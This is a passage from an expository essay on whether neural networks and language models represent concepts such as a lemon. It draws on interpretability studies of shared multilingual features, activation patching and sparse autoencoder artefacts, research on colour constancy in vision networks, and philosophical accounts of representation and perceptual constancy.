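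The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to more varied inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average. The team asked whether the bridge is present when the feature is active (specificity), whether the feature is active when the bridge is present (sensitivity), and whether changing the feature changes the output. The steering experiment in which the model identified itself as the bridge showed that changing the feature does change the output.

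To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations all came from text that fitted the label well. Weaker ones also came from text about similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. The team thought weak activations matter less because the strongest ones affect behaviour most.

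These claims are compatible. Suppose the feature is strongly active on 100 passages, all about the bridge, and weakly active on 900 about cable cars or the Eiffel Tower. Then 90% of the passages that activate the feature aren't about the bridge, but a researcher who ignores weak activations has an excellent detector for it. Weak activations may still affect the model's later layers.

The team found sensitivity harder to measure, because it is difficult to collect text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This feature was the most active on average in every language, even after the researchers removed any English in parentheses. These sentences all name the bridge, so they don't test whether the feature responds to descriptions, but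 Beckmann and Queloz note that it also responds to "the colored bridge in SF". The most persuasive result is that it responds to photographs of the bridge. The autoencoder learned only from text, so nothing in its training taught it to group pictures with words, and the model's activations for the two must already have had something in common.

Tests of another feature in the same study show how to find out what a feature's inputs have in common. This feature was active when a program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", whether the program was in Python, C or Scheme. It stayed inactive when the same misspelling appeared in English walking directions, so it was not a feature for typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. When the researchers forced it to be active on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they forced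 it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the result that correct code would have given. Each of these tests ruled out an alternative explanation of the feature, which more examples of misspelled variables would not have done.

### Languages, captions and drawings

In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the question and selected a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the computations were similar but not identical.

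The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. These results strongly suggest that the routes meet. However, the synonym features had to be about six times as active as normal, so the features the researchers found may be only part of what the model uses.

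To see how general this was, they recorded which features became active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation. If A is the set for the English version and B the set for the French one, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or a third. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, and those in the middle were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, and the improvement was especially large for pairs such as English and Chinese, where a common alphabet can't explain the overlap. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same general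 pattern in models that they trained themselves on different mixtures of languages. The models used highly similar features across languages and had language-specific processing for the output.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for a meeting point by comparing activations directly, without an autoencoder. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between activations, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way. Because a cosine is hard to interpret alone, they subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. Across 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, matching sentences had more similar activations than mismatched ones in all four models tested, most clearly in the middle layers. They found the same for pictures and their captions in two models that accept images, and for sound clips and their labels in a model that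 accepts audio.

A translation usually mentions the same names and numbers as the original, which could account for some of this similarity. Wu and colleagues controlled for this in one experiment. They compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal statements of who sold what to whom. They then swapped the two names in each statement, which kept all the words but made the meaning wrong. Most of the models still represented the sentence as closer to the correct statement than to the altered one. BLOOM, the oldest and arguably the weakest of them, did little better than chance.

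They also tried to make Llama 3 continue Spanish or Chinese texts more positively by adding to its internal state the difference between its states for the English words "Good" and "Bad". This worked about as well as using words from the language of the text. In sums such as "4=1+", where the model should write 3, they used English number words to push its state from "three" towards "two". At the best strength, the model wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of cases, so it produced the new number and then added 1 to make the sum correct. In a similar experiment on computer code, English words changed which form of a command the model wrote in up to 67% of 159 cases.

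For pictures, the researchers showed a model two coloured areas and replaced the activations for one of them with a vector for an English colour word. They left the other area unchanged to check that the vector wasn't just making the model more likely to say that colour everywhere. The replacement could make the model misidentify the area's colour, which suggests that its later layers can use a word's vector in place of what they receive from a picture. But the match between pictures and words was loose. In another model, the word closest to the activations for a plain patch of colour was the right colour word only slightly more than 20% of the time, even in the best layers.

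The similarity scores are relative. The state produced by a photograph of a lemon only has to be closer to the state produced by its own caption than to those produced by captions about buses and dogs. The two states could still differ in ways that affect the rest of the network.

A later example comes from models that process drawings as text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature that is active for prose about eyes in several languages, for the two @ signs in a face made of keyboard characters, and for lines of code that draw a face's eyes as circles. The researchers had removed comments that said what the code drew. Neither an @ sign alone nor a circle with no face around it activated the feature. The researchers found features like this in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5.

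Some of the responses were mistakes. When the researchers moved the code for a dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes, the feature for mouths became most active on the dog's red collar. In a drawing by a person, features for noses became active only after the researchers moved the code for the nose after the code for the eyes. The researchers could also steer the model's drawings. Lowering a feature for smiles first straightened a smiling mouth, then turned it into a frown. But the best features for steering were those that become active just before a word such as "smile", not those that respond to a smile already present. The model may therefore use related but separate states to recognise a smile and to draw one. The researchers ask readers to treat all these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Also, although the inputs look very different to us, the model received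 them all as strings of characters.

### From descriptions to words

Descriptions are a harder test than translations because they can pick out a thing without naming it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions and asked for the matching words. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the right word for 79.5% of descriptions with one worked example in the prompt, and for 89.5% with 24 examples. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and larger models generally did better.

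The researchers checked whether the model was just copying pairs from its prompt. They included the description it had to name in the prompt, but paired it with a wrong label such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often. This rules out copying from the prompt, but dictionary entries in the model's training data could still have helped.

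Xu and colleagues recorded the internal state that each description produced and calculated how similar each concept's state was to every other concept's. They did this with different sets of worked examples and correlated the resulting tables of similarities. The table from 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the table from a single example and at 0.97 with the table from 24. The relations among the concepts therefore stayed much the same when the surrounding text changed.

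This is weaker than showing that different descriptions lead to the same state. Rotating a city map by 90 degrees preserves every distance on it but changes the station's coordinates. Similarly, two sets of states can have identical tables of similarities while LEMON has a different position in each, and a later layer that had learned to respond to one position might not respond to the other. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these states when they generate ordinary text.

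The states produced from descriptions also lacked some of the information a photograph would provide. The researchers used these states to predict which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by how much people agree with each other. They were wrong most often when people had relied on colour or texture. A model could therefore reach a state for lemons through a description and still represent the look of the skin poorly.

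### Copying a state from one route into another

Most of the evidence so far shows that two routes produce similar internal states. Activation patching is a more direct test of whether the rest of the network uses those states in the same way. Suppose a model is given a French description of a sour yellow fruit that people squeeze over fish. A researcher records the state at the end of the description and inserts it into a run on an English sentence about a plum, in place of the state for "plum". If the model continues in English about sour juice, its later layers can use the state from the French description as they would use one from an English word.

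Two controls would make the result convincing. The model should keep responding in English, because a switch to French would suggest that the researcher had copied information about the language as well as the fruit. Copying a state from a description of limes should also have a different effect. A failure would be less informative, since the researcher might have chosen the wrong layer or position.

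Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran experiments of this kind on translation, and one of their examples is LEMON. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 two prompts, each with five worked examples. The first prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the second was to translate *citron* from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's output. They averaged the results over 200 such pairs.

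| Layer of the copied state | What the model says |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | The Chinese word for "lemon" (no change) |
| 12–16 | The Italian word for "lemon" |
| 17–31 | The Italian word for "book" |

In the middle rows of this process, the copied state changed the output language but not the concept. The model evidently determined the language before the concept, so it processes the two at least partly separately.

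The more important combination is a change of concept without a change of language. To produce it, the researchers copied the state at the German word for "book" into the position of *citron*, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started copying in the first half of the network, the model usually gave the Chinese word for "book". But the copied state might still have been specific to German, and the model might simply have translated from German instead of French.

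Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the states for "book" from five prompts with different input languages, which were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose the state for a concept C in language *i* is a sum z_C + z_i, with one part for the concept and one for the language. The average over *k* languages is

z_C + (z_1 + … + z_k) ÷ k,

which leaves the concept intact and blurs the language. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use. In fact the average made the right Chinese word more probable than a single state did. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages brought no such gain. The researchers saw the same improvement from averaging across languages in several other models, including Llama 3 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

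The result could also occur if the model had five unrelated states for BOOK, one per language, and later layers added up the support each state gave to the Chinese word. The average would contain each state at a fifth of its strength, and together the five would give as much support as one full state. The routes would then join late, without sharing a state. The overlap of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the similarities that Wu and colleagues measured make this less likely, but they come from different models.

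Copied states can produce definitions as well as translations. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition, and the model defined the copied concept. Its definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when asked directly, or closer. This suggests that the state carries information about the thing and not only a link to words for it.

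Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the translation test at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of concepts and required the model to produce the whole word, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured only the beginnings of words, and different words such as "organ" and "organizer" can begin the same way. In one example, the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. When the researchers inserted an average of states for MILL from other language pairs, the model wrote *moulin*, the French for "mill".

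For most pairs of languages, a model with an inserted state named the concept at least as accurately as a model that translated the word for it normally, even early in training. States from English alone and averages over other languages also worked about equally well from early on. If the model had started with a separate state for each language and merged them later, the English states should have worked long before the averages did. The output language mattered more than the input language. Inserted states brought the largest gains for English, smaller ones for Chinese and the smallest for Russian. They often failed for rare words.

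Native speakers then read the outputs and found that some of the gains didn't reflect better translation. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without intervention, the model translated it as "avocado", which the researchers' word list counted as wrong. With an averaged state from other languages, it wrote "attorney". Körner and colleagues point out that this changes which meaning the model selects, not how well it can translate. The result still gives some support to the idea that the averaged state represents a concept. Many languages have separate words for lawyers and avocados, so averaging over them keeps the lawyer meaning and drops the avocado meaning, which was present only because the two French words are spelled the same. If averaging also removed what is specific to the French word *citron*, the resulting state would be closer to the concept LEMON than to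 any word for it.

Even when the output was wrong, it was more often close in meaning to the right word, such as "dress" for SKIRT or "drink" for LIQUOR, than unrelated to it. The inserted states therefore still carried some of the right information.

These experiments cover common nouns, single-word translation and models that are small by current standards. In all of them the copied state came from a word. Xu and colleagues obtained states from descriptions but didn't copy them into other runs. Wu and colleagues inserted a vector for a word while the model processed a picture, rather than a state the model had reached by reading. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) have begun to trace and patch whole circuits in models that process images and text. They report that visual and semantic concepts come together in stages, and that distinct visual circuits can handle some mathematical reasoning.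 A natural next step would be the full test of copying a state from a photograph or a French description of a lemon into a run on an English story about a lemon, and seeing how the model continues the story.

### Features that the tool creates or hides

Patching also has the advantage of copying the model's activations as they are, whereas evidence from sparse autoencoders depends on how the autoencoder divides those activations up. Barez and colleagues list several ways this division can go wrong. An autoencoder may learn duplicates of one feature, split a feature into narrower ones, activate a narrow feature in some cases where a broad one should be active, or learn different features when retrained from another random starting point.

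Splitting can hide the fact that routes meet. Suppose the model's state for "lemon" is s + e and its state for *citron* is s + f, where s is a part for the fruit, e a part for English and f a part for French, all perpendicular and of length 1. An autoencoder could learn the features s, e and f. Each word would then need two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. Or it could learn one feature along s + e and another along s + f, so that each word needed only one feature, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty because the penalty is proportional to total strength. A researcher would then find separate English and French lemon features and might conclude that the routes never meet, although both states contain s.

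This saving requires a separate feature for every combination of word and language, and a larger autoencoder has room for more of them. The same saving leads to absorption. For example, a feature for citrus fruit may be active for limes and oranges but not for lemons, because a lemon feature already includes the citrus part. Someone who used the citrus feature to test whether the model represents lemons as citrus fruit would get the wrong answer.

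An autoencoder with too few features can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the states for a photograph of a lemon and for the word "lemon" both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. A single feature halfway between them would be active for both and would capture cos² 30°, or 75%, of the squared length of each. The researcher would see one feature uniting the two routes, but the remaining quarter would differ between them, and later layers might depend on it.

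Gaps of that size are realistic. Templeton and colleagues reported only that their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. In the largest autoencoder, which supplied the Golden Gate Bridge feature, about 65% of the features were also "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The bridge feature itself is probably not an artefact of the autoencoder, because steering with it had the effect you would expect from its label. But with gaps this large, finding one shared feature is poor evidence that the whole state is shared, and part of the state could still be shared even if no shared feature is found.

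### Language-specific processing and shortcuts

When different routes meet inside a network, they may meet in a representation that is closer to one route than to the others. The logit lens takes a model's final step, which turns activations into probabilities for words, and applies it to an earlier layer to show which word the model is closest to at that point. When Wu and colleagues used it on Llama 3 reading Chinese, the model's states were closer to the next word in English than to the next word in Chinese from about layer 17 until layer 31. A model trained mainly on Chinese showed the reverse when it read English.

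Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, found that language models working in other languages use English internally mostly for words such as nouns, and less for grammatical words. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers represented the nouns "water", "lake" and "sun" in English, but not the other parts of speech. Models trained on a less varied mix of languages relied on English more.

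Several results count against the strongest form of the idea that the shared state is just the English word, with the model translating everything into English before it does anything else. BLOOM learned from a fairly balanced mixture of languages and favours none of them in its middle layers, but its states for translated sentences are still alike. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features respond to many languages but have stronger direct links to English output words than to words in other languages, so English looks more like a default for output. A researcher could also test the idea with "lemon", which in English can mean an unreliable car. If French text about *citrons* activated whatever the model uses for unreliable cars, the meeting point would be an English word. If it didn't, the state would be more like a concept.

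Shallower routes can also bypass the state that other routes share. By the second checkpoint, EuroLLM had learned to copy words reliably, and early in training it often copied when it should have translated. It later translated the French *coin*, which means "corner", as "coin". It also copied *tour*, but when a state from other languages was inserted, it wrote "tower". The model could therefore use the shared state for TOWER, but it normally answered by matching spelling.

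Beckmann and Queloz collect evidence that this mixture is typical. Language models memorise passages, learn which short strings of words tend to follow one another and exploit shallow correlations, but they also have features that unify many inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the two when it does arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the answer along one path and works out the last digit along another. The feature that adds a final 6 to a final 9 is also active in tables of astronomical observations, and in references to journal articles, where the volume number and the year before the journal's founding add up to the year of publication. This feature is very general, but it handles only one digit, so the model still needs the rough estimate.

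A model may usually recognise lemons through a shared state but sometimes rely on matched spelling or a familiar phrase. Finding the shared state therefore doesn't show that it produced the correct answer on a particular input. To test that, a researcher would have to disrupt the state on that input and check whether the model still answers correctly.

### Which arrangements would count as having LEMON

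The four positions disagree about how much depends on whether routes meet.

| Arrangement | Defining test | Millikan | Burge | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes meet in one state | Yes, if the test looks for a single causal part | Yes, if the state serves to track lemons | Not decided by this | Yes, if the model reasons with the state |
| Routes join only at the output | Only if naming is the test | At best several concepts of one thing | Not decided by this | Not if naming is all they do |
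| Separate states inform one another | Not if the test requires a single part | Yes, if the states serve to track lemons | Not decided by this | Yes, if the model reasons with what they share |

If a defining test settles whether a network has a concept, then which arrangements qualify depends on the test. Freiesleben's criterion requires a part of the model that becomes active for lemons and whose removal takes away their role in the model's predictions. A shared state could meet this criterion, but linked states probably wouldn't, because removing the state for *citron* would leave the one for photographs in place. A test that required only correct names would accept all three arrangements, including the one in which news about French prices can't be used in English.

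It matters to Millikan whether the routes meet inside the network, but she never required a single representation. She could accept linked states as readily as a shared one, provided that the model's history makes lemons what they track. Routes that join only at the output would resemble her redundant concepts, with one concept of lemons for photographs and another for French text. A shared state isn't sufficient either, since its history might have given it the function of tracking citrus fruit in general, or only words.

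Burge's criterion is about perception: a system meets it if it can separate the properties of a lemon from those of the light reaching the system. A system without this ability could still reach the same state from a photograph of a lemon and the word *citron*, and a system with it might keep its visual states entirely apart from its words. So for Burge, none of the three arrangements would settle whether a system meets the criterion.

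If use matters most, the experiment in which Llama 2 defined a concept from an inserted state is more interesting than those in which it translated a word, but the definition could still be a memorised phrase. To show that the model can use the concept, researchers would have to insert a state for LEMON into a story about something made of glass and check that the model predicts the object will shatter rather than produce juice.

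## Whether a stable internal response amounts to constancy

Researchers often call a feature invariant when it responds in the same way to one thing in different pictures, sentences or languages. A feature can be invariant without tracking anything. For example, a unit whose activation is always 5 responds identically to a lemon at noon, a lemon at dusk, a lime and a bus. Constancy, as Burge describes it, requires a response that stays the same for one thing while the stimulation changes. The response must also differ for different things, or it would carry no information about which one is present.

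A single ratio can measure both requirements:

ratio = variation between things ÷ variation for one thing across conditions.

Suppose a researcher photographs a lemon and a lime at noon and at dusk, and records the activations of three units.

| Unit | Lemon, noon | Lemon, dusk | Lime, noon | Lime, dusk | Variance between fruits | Variance within a fruit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
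| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| B | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 12.25 | 0.25 | 49 |

Unit C's average activation is 8.5 for the lemon and 1.5 for the lime. Both averages are 3.5 from their midpoint, so the variance between the fruits is 3.5², or 12.25. Each reading is 0.5 from its own fruit's average, so the variance within a fruit is 0.5², or 0.25. Unit B responds to the light as much as to the fruit. An activation of 5 in unit B could come from a lemon at dusk or a lime at noon, just as 80 units of light could come from a white card in the shade or a grey card in the sun.

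The ratio depends heavily on which things the researcher compares and under which conditions. A unit for citrus fruit would score well if she compared lemons with plums, but badly if she compared lemons with limes. Unit B would look excellent if she took all her photographs at noon. So a high ratio means little unless she also reports both the things and the conditions.

### Three tests for a feature

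The ratio combines two questions that are worth testing separately, and it leaves out a third.

In the same-thing test, the researcher holds the thing fixed and varies the conditions. She photographs one lemon from several angles, at several distances and under several lamps, and checks whether the feature's activation hardly changes. Burge's account of constancy motivates this test.

In the look-alike test, the researcher keeps the input as similar as possible while changing the object it shows. No network can respond differently to two identical inputs, so the inputs must contain some clue to which object is present. A yellow fruit under green light can send the same light to the camera as a green fruit under white light. The researcher could therefore paste the same fruit-shaped patch of pixels into a green-lit scene and a white-lit one. A feature for yellow fruit should be active only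 in the green-lit scene, while a feature that responds to the patch's pixel values would be equally active in both.

The look-alike test addresses Dretske's problem of whether a state represents a thing or the stimulus that the thing produces. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises this problem. Williams and colleagues raise a similar question about things in the world when they ask what makes a representation one of cats and not of "cat-shaped things". To run the test for lemons, a researcher could use a lemon-shaped bar of soap.

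The conditions test checks whether the network still carries information about the light, the angle or the distance. It is motivated by Cohen's view that perceivers register the changed conditions as well as what stays the same. A voice sounds equally loud from across the room and from a metre away, but listeners can still hear a difference. The ratio for a single feature doesn't measure this, so the researcher needs a second probe to decode the light from the same layer. If the probe succeeds, the network may represent the fruit and the light separately, though the probe could also have found information that the network never uses. If the network has discarded information about the light, it might still recognise lemons well, but it wouldn't register the changed light as human perceivers do.

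Interpretability researchers often label a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. This practice omits the look-alike test, because a list of the strongest examples contains no near misses. It also omits the conditions test, because it examines one feature and not what the rest of the layer carries. Even varied examples don't provide the same-thing test, because the researcher has selected them for strong activation. If the feature misses every lemon at dusk, no lemon at dusk will appear on the list. Some studies go further, such as Anthropic's look-alike test, which checked that a feature for misspelled variables did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose.

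### Buckner on nuisance variation

Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, can name a chair from many angles, even though its front doesn't look much like its back. Engineers call size, position and rotation "nuisance variables" because they change the picture without changing the kind of thing in it. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner sets out to explain how the networks recognize objects despite these changes.

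A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture. Each filter gives a high output wherever its pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. A pooling unit passes on only the largest output from several neighbouring places. If a filter's outputs at four neighbouring places are 0, 9, 0 and 0, the pooling unit passes on 9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 9 and 0, and the pooling unit still passes on 9. The next layer can therefore detect angles made of such edges even when the edges shift slightly. Each further round of filtering and pooling adds some tolerance, until the last layers respond to whole objects in many poses.

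Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction and describes it with a metaphor from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues. If every picture is a point in a space of perceived similarity, the pictures of chairs form one sheet and the pictures of tables another. At first the sheets are crumpled together like a ball of paper. Each layer unfolds them a little, until a simple boundary can separate chairs from tables.

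Buckner uses this to interpret a passage in John Locke, who wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be of no particular kind and yet of all kinds at once. George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a figure. Buckner suggests that the general idea is a region of the transformed space, which covers triangles of every kind and needn't look like any of them. He also thinks a network can go from a general idea back to particular examples. Engineers have built networks that generate new pictures of chairs in chosen poses, although the generating network has to fill in some detail that pooling discards.

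Buckner defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of tasks, one format is more abstract than another if it better tolerates the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. He asks for tolerance instead of perfect invariance because everyday categories such as chairs have no essence that survives every change.

He claims that these networks model how mammals form category representations. He doesn't try to show that they have concepts in the sense associated with Gottlob Frege, which would require agreement between thinkers and objective standards of correctness. But he thinks the process extends beyond the senses. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received board positions as symbols, and its convolutional networks found patterns that remain when the board is rotated or reflected. He leaves open whether such a network could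 learn to recognise cardinal number or logical validity unaided.

Buckner's account explains how a network could pass the same-thing test. It doesn't show that the network would also pass the look-alike test, and pooling gives a reason to doubt that it would. The unit in the example is active if there is an edge at the first, second, third or fourth place, so the network has the kind of list that troubled Dretske built into it. A network could similarly recognise chairs by pooling a front-view detector with a back-view detector, and its stable response would then reflect a list of views. The best evidence that a network isn't merely using a list is success under conditions that weren't in training.

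What counts as a nuisance also depends on the task. The colour of the light is a nuisance when naming fruit but useful when guessing the time of day. Buckner cites evidence that a network trained on only one task needn't discard information that is a nuisance for that task. In 2016, Hong and colleagues found that in networks trained to recognise objects, information about nuisance variables such as position was most accessible in the deepest layers. Buckner's explanation is that any property of an object is easier to represent once the system represents the object. So these networks did well on the conditions test, at least for the variables Hong and colleagues examined.

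### Networks trained to see through the light

Colour gives a cleaner test, because researchers can compute exactly what each light does to each surface. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, rendered 446,400 pictures of objects floating in a room under 279 natural lights. The objects had 2,115 shapes and 1,600 surface colours, taken from a standard set of paint samples called Munsell chips. Each picture had three channels, which imitated the three types of cone cell in the human eye. The networks had to identify which of the 1,600 chips matched the object. The researchers trained ten copies of a small convolutional network, DeepCC, on all the lights, and ten copies of a control network under a single standard light.

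The researchers then tested the networks under four new lights, using 330 of the colours. They scored constancy as

index = 1 − (error ÷ shift),

where the shift is how far the light moves the chip's colour and the error is how far the network's answer is from the right chip. If the light moves a colour by 10 units and the network picks the right chip, the index is 1. If it makes no allowance for the light and is wrong by the full 10 units, the index is 0. If it picks a neighbouring chip 7.3 units away, which is the typical distance between neighbours, the index is 0.27.

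DeepCC usually picked the right chip, with a median accuracy of 80% and a median index of 1. The control network had scored 86% on new objects under the standard light, but its median accuracy under the new lights was 0. A researcher who varied only the shapes and positions of the objects would have found the control network's responses stable. DeepCC also succeeded under reddish and greenish lights outside its training range, so it had evidently learned more than the specific lights used in training. Its average index was lower, however, under the red light (0.64) than under the yellow one (0.86), which resembled daylight in its training data.

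To find out how DeepCC did this, the researchers changed the surroundings. When they removed the six coloured patches from the back wall of the room, the median index fell to about 0.6. When they instead made the patches look as they would under the standard light, it fell to about 0.2. Finally, they pasted an object lit by one of the new lights into a room lit by the standard light. The index fell below zero, and DeepCC did no better than the control network.

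This last failure is good evidence of constancy. The pasted object sent the same light as before, but the room now indicated that the lighting was neutral, so a system that takes account of the lighting should judge the surface to be a different colour. DeepCC's answers changed with the surroundings even though the object's pixels stayed the same, as they should on the look-alike test.

Linear probes on each layer showed the constancy index rising steadily through the network, with no single layer where constancy began. Training treated every wrong answer as equally wrong, so DeepCC was never taught that orange is closer to red than to blue. Yet in its first fully connected layer, the internal states for different chips lay roughly along the human dimensions of hue, lightness and colourfulness, and a best fit to the Munsell arrangement accounted for 91% of the variation. Four other networks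 were more accurate than DeepCC, but the best fit in any of their layers accounted for only 53%. A network can therefore have excellent colour constancy without arranging colours as people do.

In a later study of shades of grey, *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on rendered scenes to produce one map of surface reflectance and another of illumination. This design includes the conditions test, because the network can't do well if it discards information about the light.

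This network and human observers did the same task. One patch lay in the shadow of a large sphere and another lay under a lamp, and the observer adjusted the second patch until its surface seemed to match the first. Suppose the shaded patch reflects 40% of the light that reaches it, and the patch under the lamp receives twice as much light. An observer who matches the light reaching the eye will choose a reflectance of 20%, and one with perfect constancy will choose 40%. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for the first choice and 1 for the second, so a choice of 28% scores about 0.5.

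The network averaged 0.79 and the people between 0.3 and 0.4, though the scenes were artificial and appeared on a flat screen, which probably made the task harder for people. Both had some constancy, but they relied on different clues. When the researchers made the contrast between each patch and its immediate surroundings uninformative, people's average fell to 0.09 and the network's hardly changed. When they removed the shadows from the floor, the network got much worse and people did almost as well as before.

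Flachot and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on scenes made by ray tracing, a more realistic rendering method that leaves more speckle in the shadows. Its score rose to 0.97. But when they removed every clue to the light except the speckle, it still scored slightly above zero, at 0.07. The network had learned to use the speckle, which gave people no help. This network would look better than the first by the variance ratio, but it might well do worse on photographs, which don't contain this speckle. The researchers recommend always including a condition in which success should be impossible and a stable response is therefore evidence of a shortcut.

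### Inputs that only the network finds alike

In every experiment so far, researchers chose what to vary. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found a way to reveal invariances that nobody had thought to test. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. For example, two lights made of different wavelengths can look identical to people because they affect the cone cells equally.

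To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage, then repeatedly adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted the result only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random pictures match each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the photograph. In networks that pass information only forwards, a match at one stage carries through to all later ones.

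People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers for early stages were easy to recognise. For the last stages of all ten standard vision networks, people did little better than guessing, which would give about 6%, and many of the images looked like noise. The results were similar for two networks that recognise speech, where people picked a word from 793. Training vision networks without category labels, or on pictures that made them rely less on texture, didn't help.

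Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it, helped in part. People could recognise these networks' metamers more often, though still much less often than ordinary photographs. Resistance to being fooled doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks it had no significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were. Other networks also often failed to recognise a network's metamers, and their success was a good predictor of people's. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those its task requires.

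Because of these invariances, a network can respond identically to images that look completely different to people, such as a lemon and a field of static. In the more familiar, opposite fault, noise too faint for people to see changes the network's answer. Buckner knew about that fault and argued that convolutional networks could still explain abstraction at a coarser level, for natural pictures. The same defence may also cover metamers, since static that happens to excite a lemon unit hardly ever occurs in nature.

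How much metamers count against a network's having LEMON depends on one's view of error. Millikan would treat the network's response to the static as a mistake, like a child's mistaking a wax lemon for a real one, provided that the network's history made lemons its target. The static is a bigger problem for anyone who defines a unit's content by the inputs that activate it, because the static activates the unit just as photographs of lemons do. Even if a network passes the same-thing test on thousands of photographs, researchers still know little about what else would produce the same response.

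### Models that can answer questions about what they see

Vision-language models take both pictures and text, so researchers can ask them about constancy directly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on ConstancyBench, a set of 236 experiments on colour, size and shape. Most of the material was photographs and videos, with some pictures from classic psychology experiments. Average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, but with a lot of scatter. OpenAI's o1 had the highest overall accuracy, 91%, while GPT-4o scored 84%.

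The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. But higher scores wouldn't settle whether the models have what Sun and colleagues call "functional constancy", a genuine invariance to physical changes, or "correlational constancy", a by-product of the data they have seen. Sun and colleagues suspect that simple geometric shortcuts explain the good results for shape.

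A model could also use general knowledge as a shortcut. If a photograph shows a plate at an angle, its outline is an ellipse, but a model can answer "round" because plates usually are. A look-alike test would use an oval platter, tilted so that its outline in the photograph is a circle. A model that works out the tilt should answer "oval", and one that relies on the outline or its knowledge of plates should answer "round". Researchers could also probe the model's internal states for the tilt. Together, these two results would be more informative about the model than higher accuracy on ordinary plates.

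### What corresponds to light in text

A model that reads only text doesn't have to allow for changes in light or viewpoint. The nearest counterparts are changes in wording, language and context. The same-thing test would compare the model's internal responses to "lemon", *citron* and a description of the fruit. The features that Anthropic found to be shared across languages do well on tests of this kind. The conditions test would check that the model still registers which language the text is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this through separate features for language.

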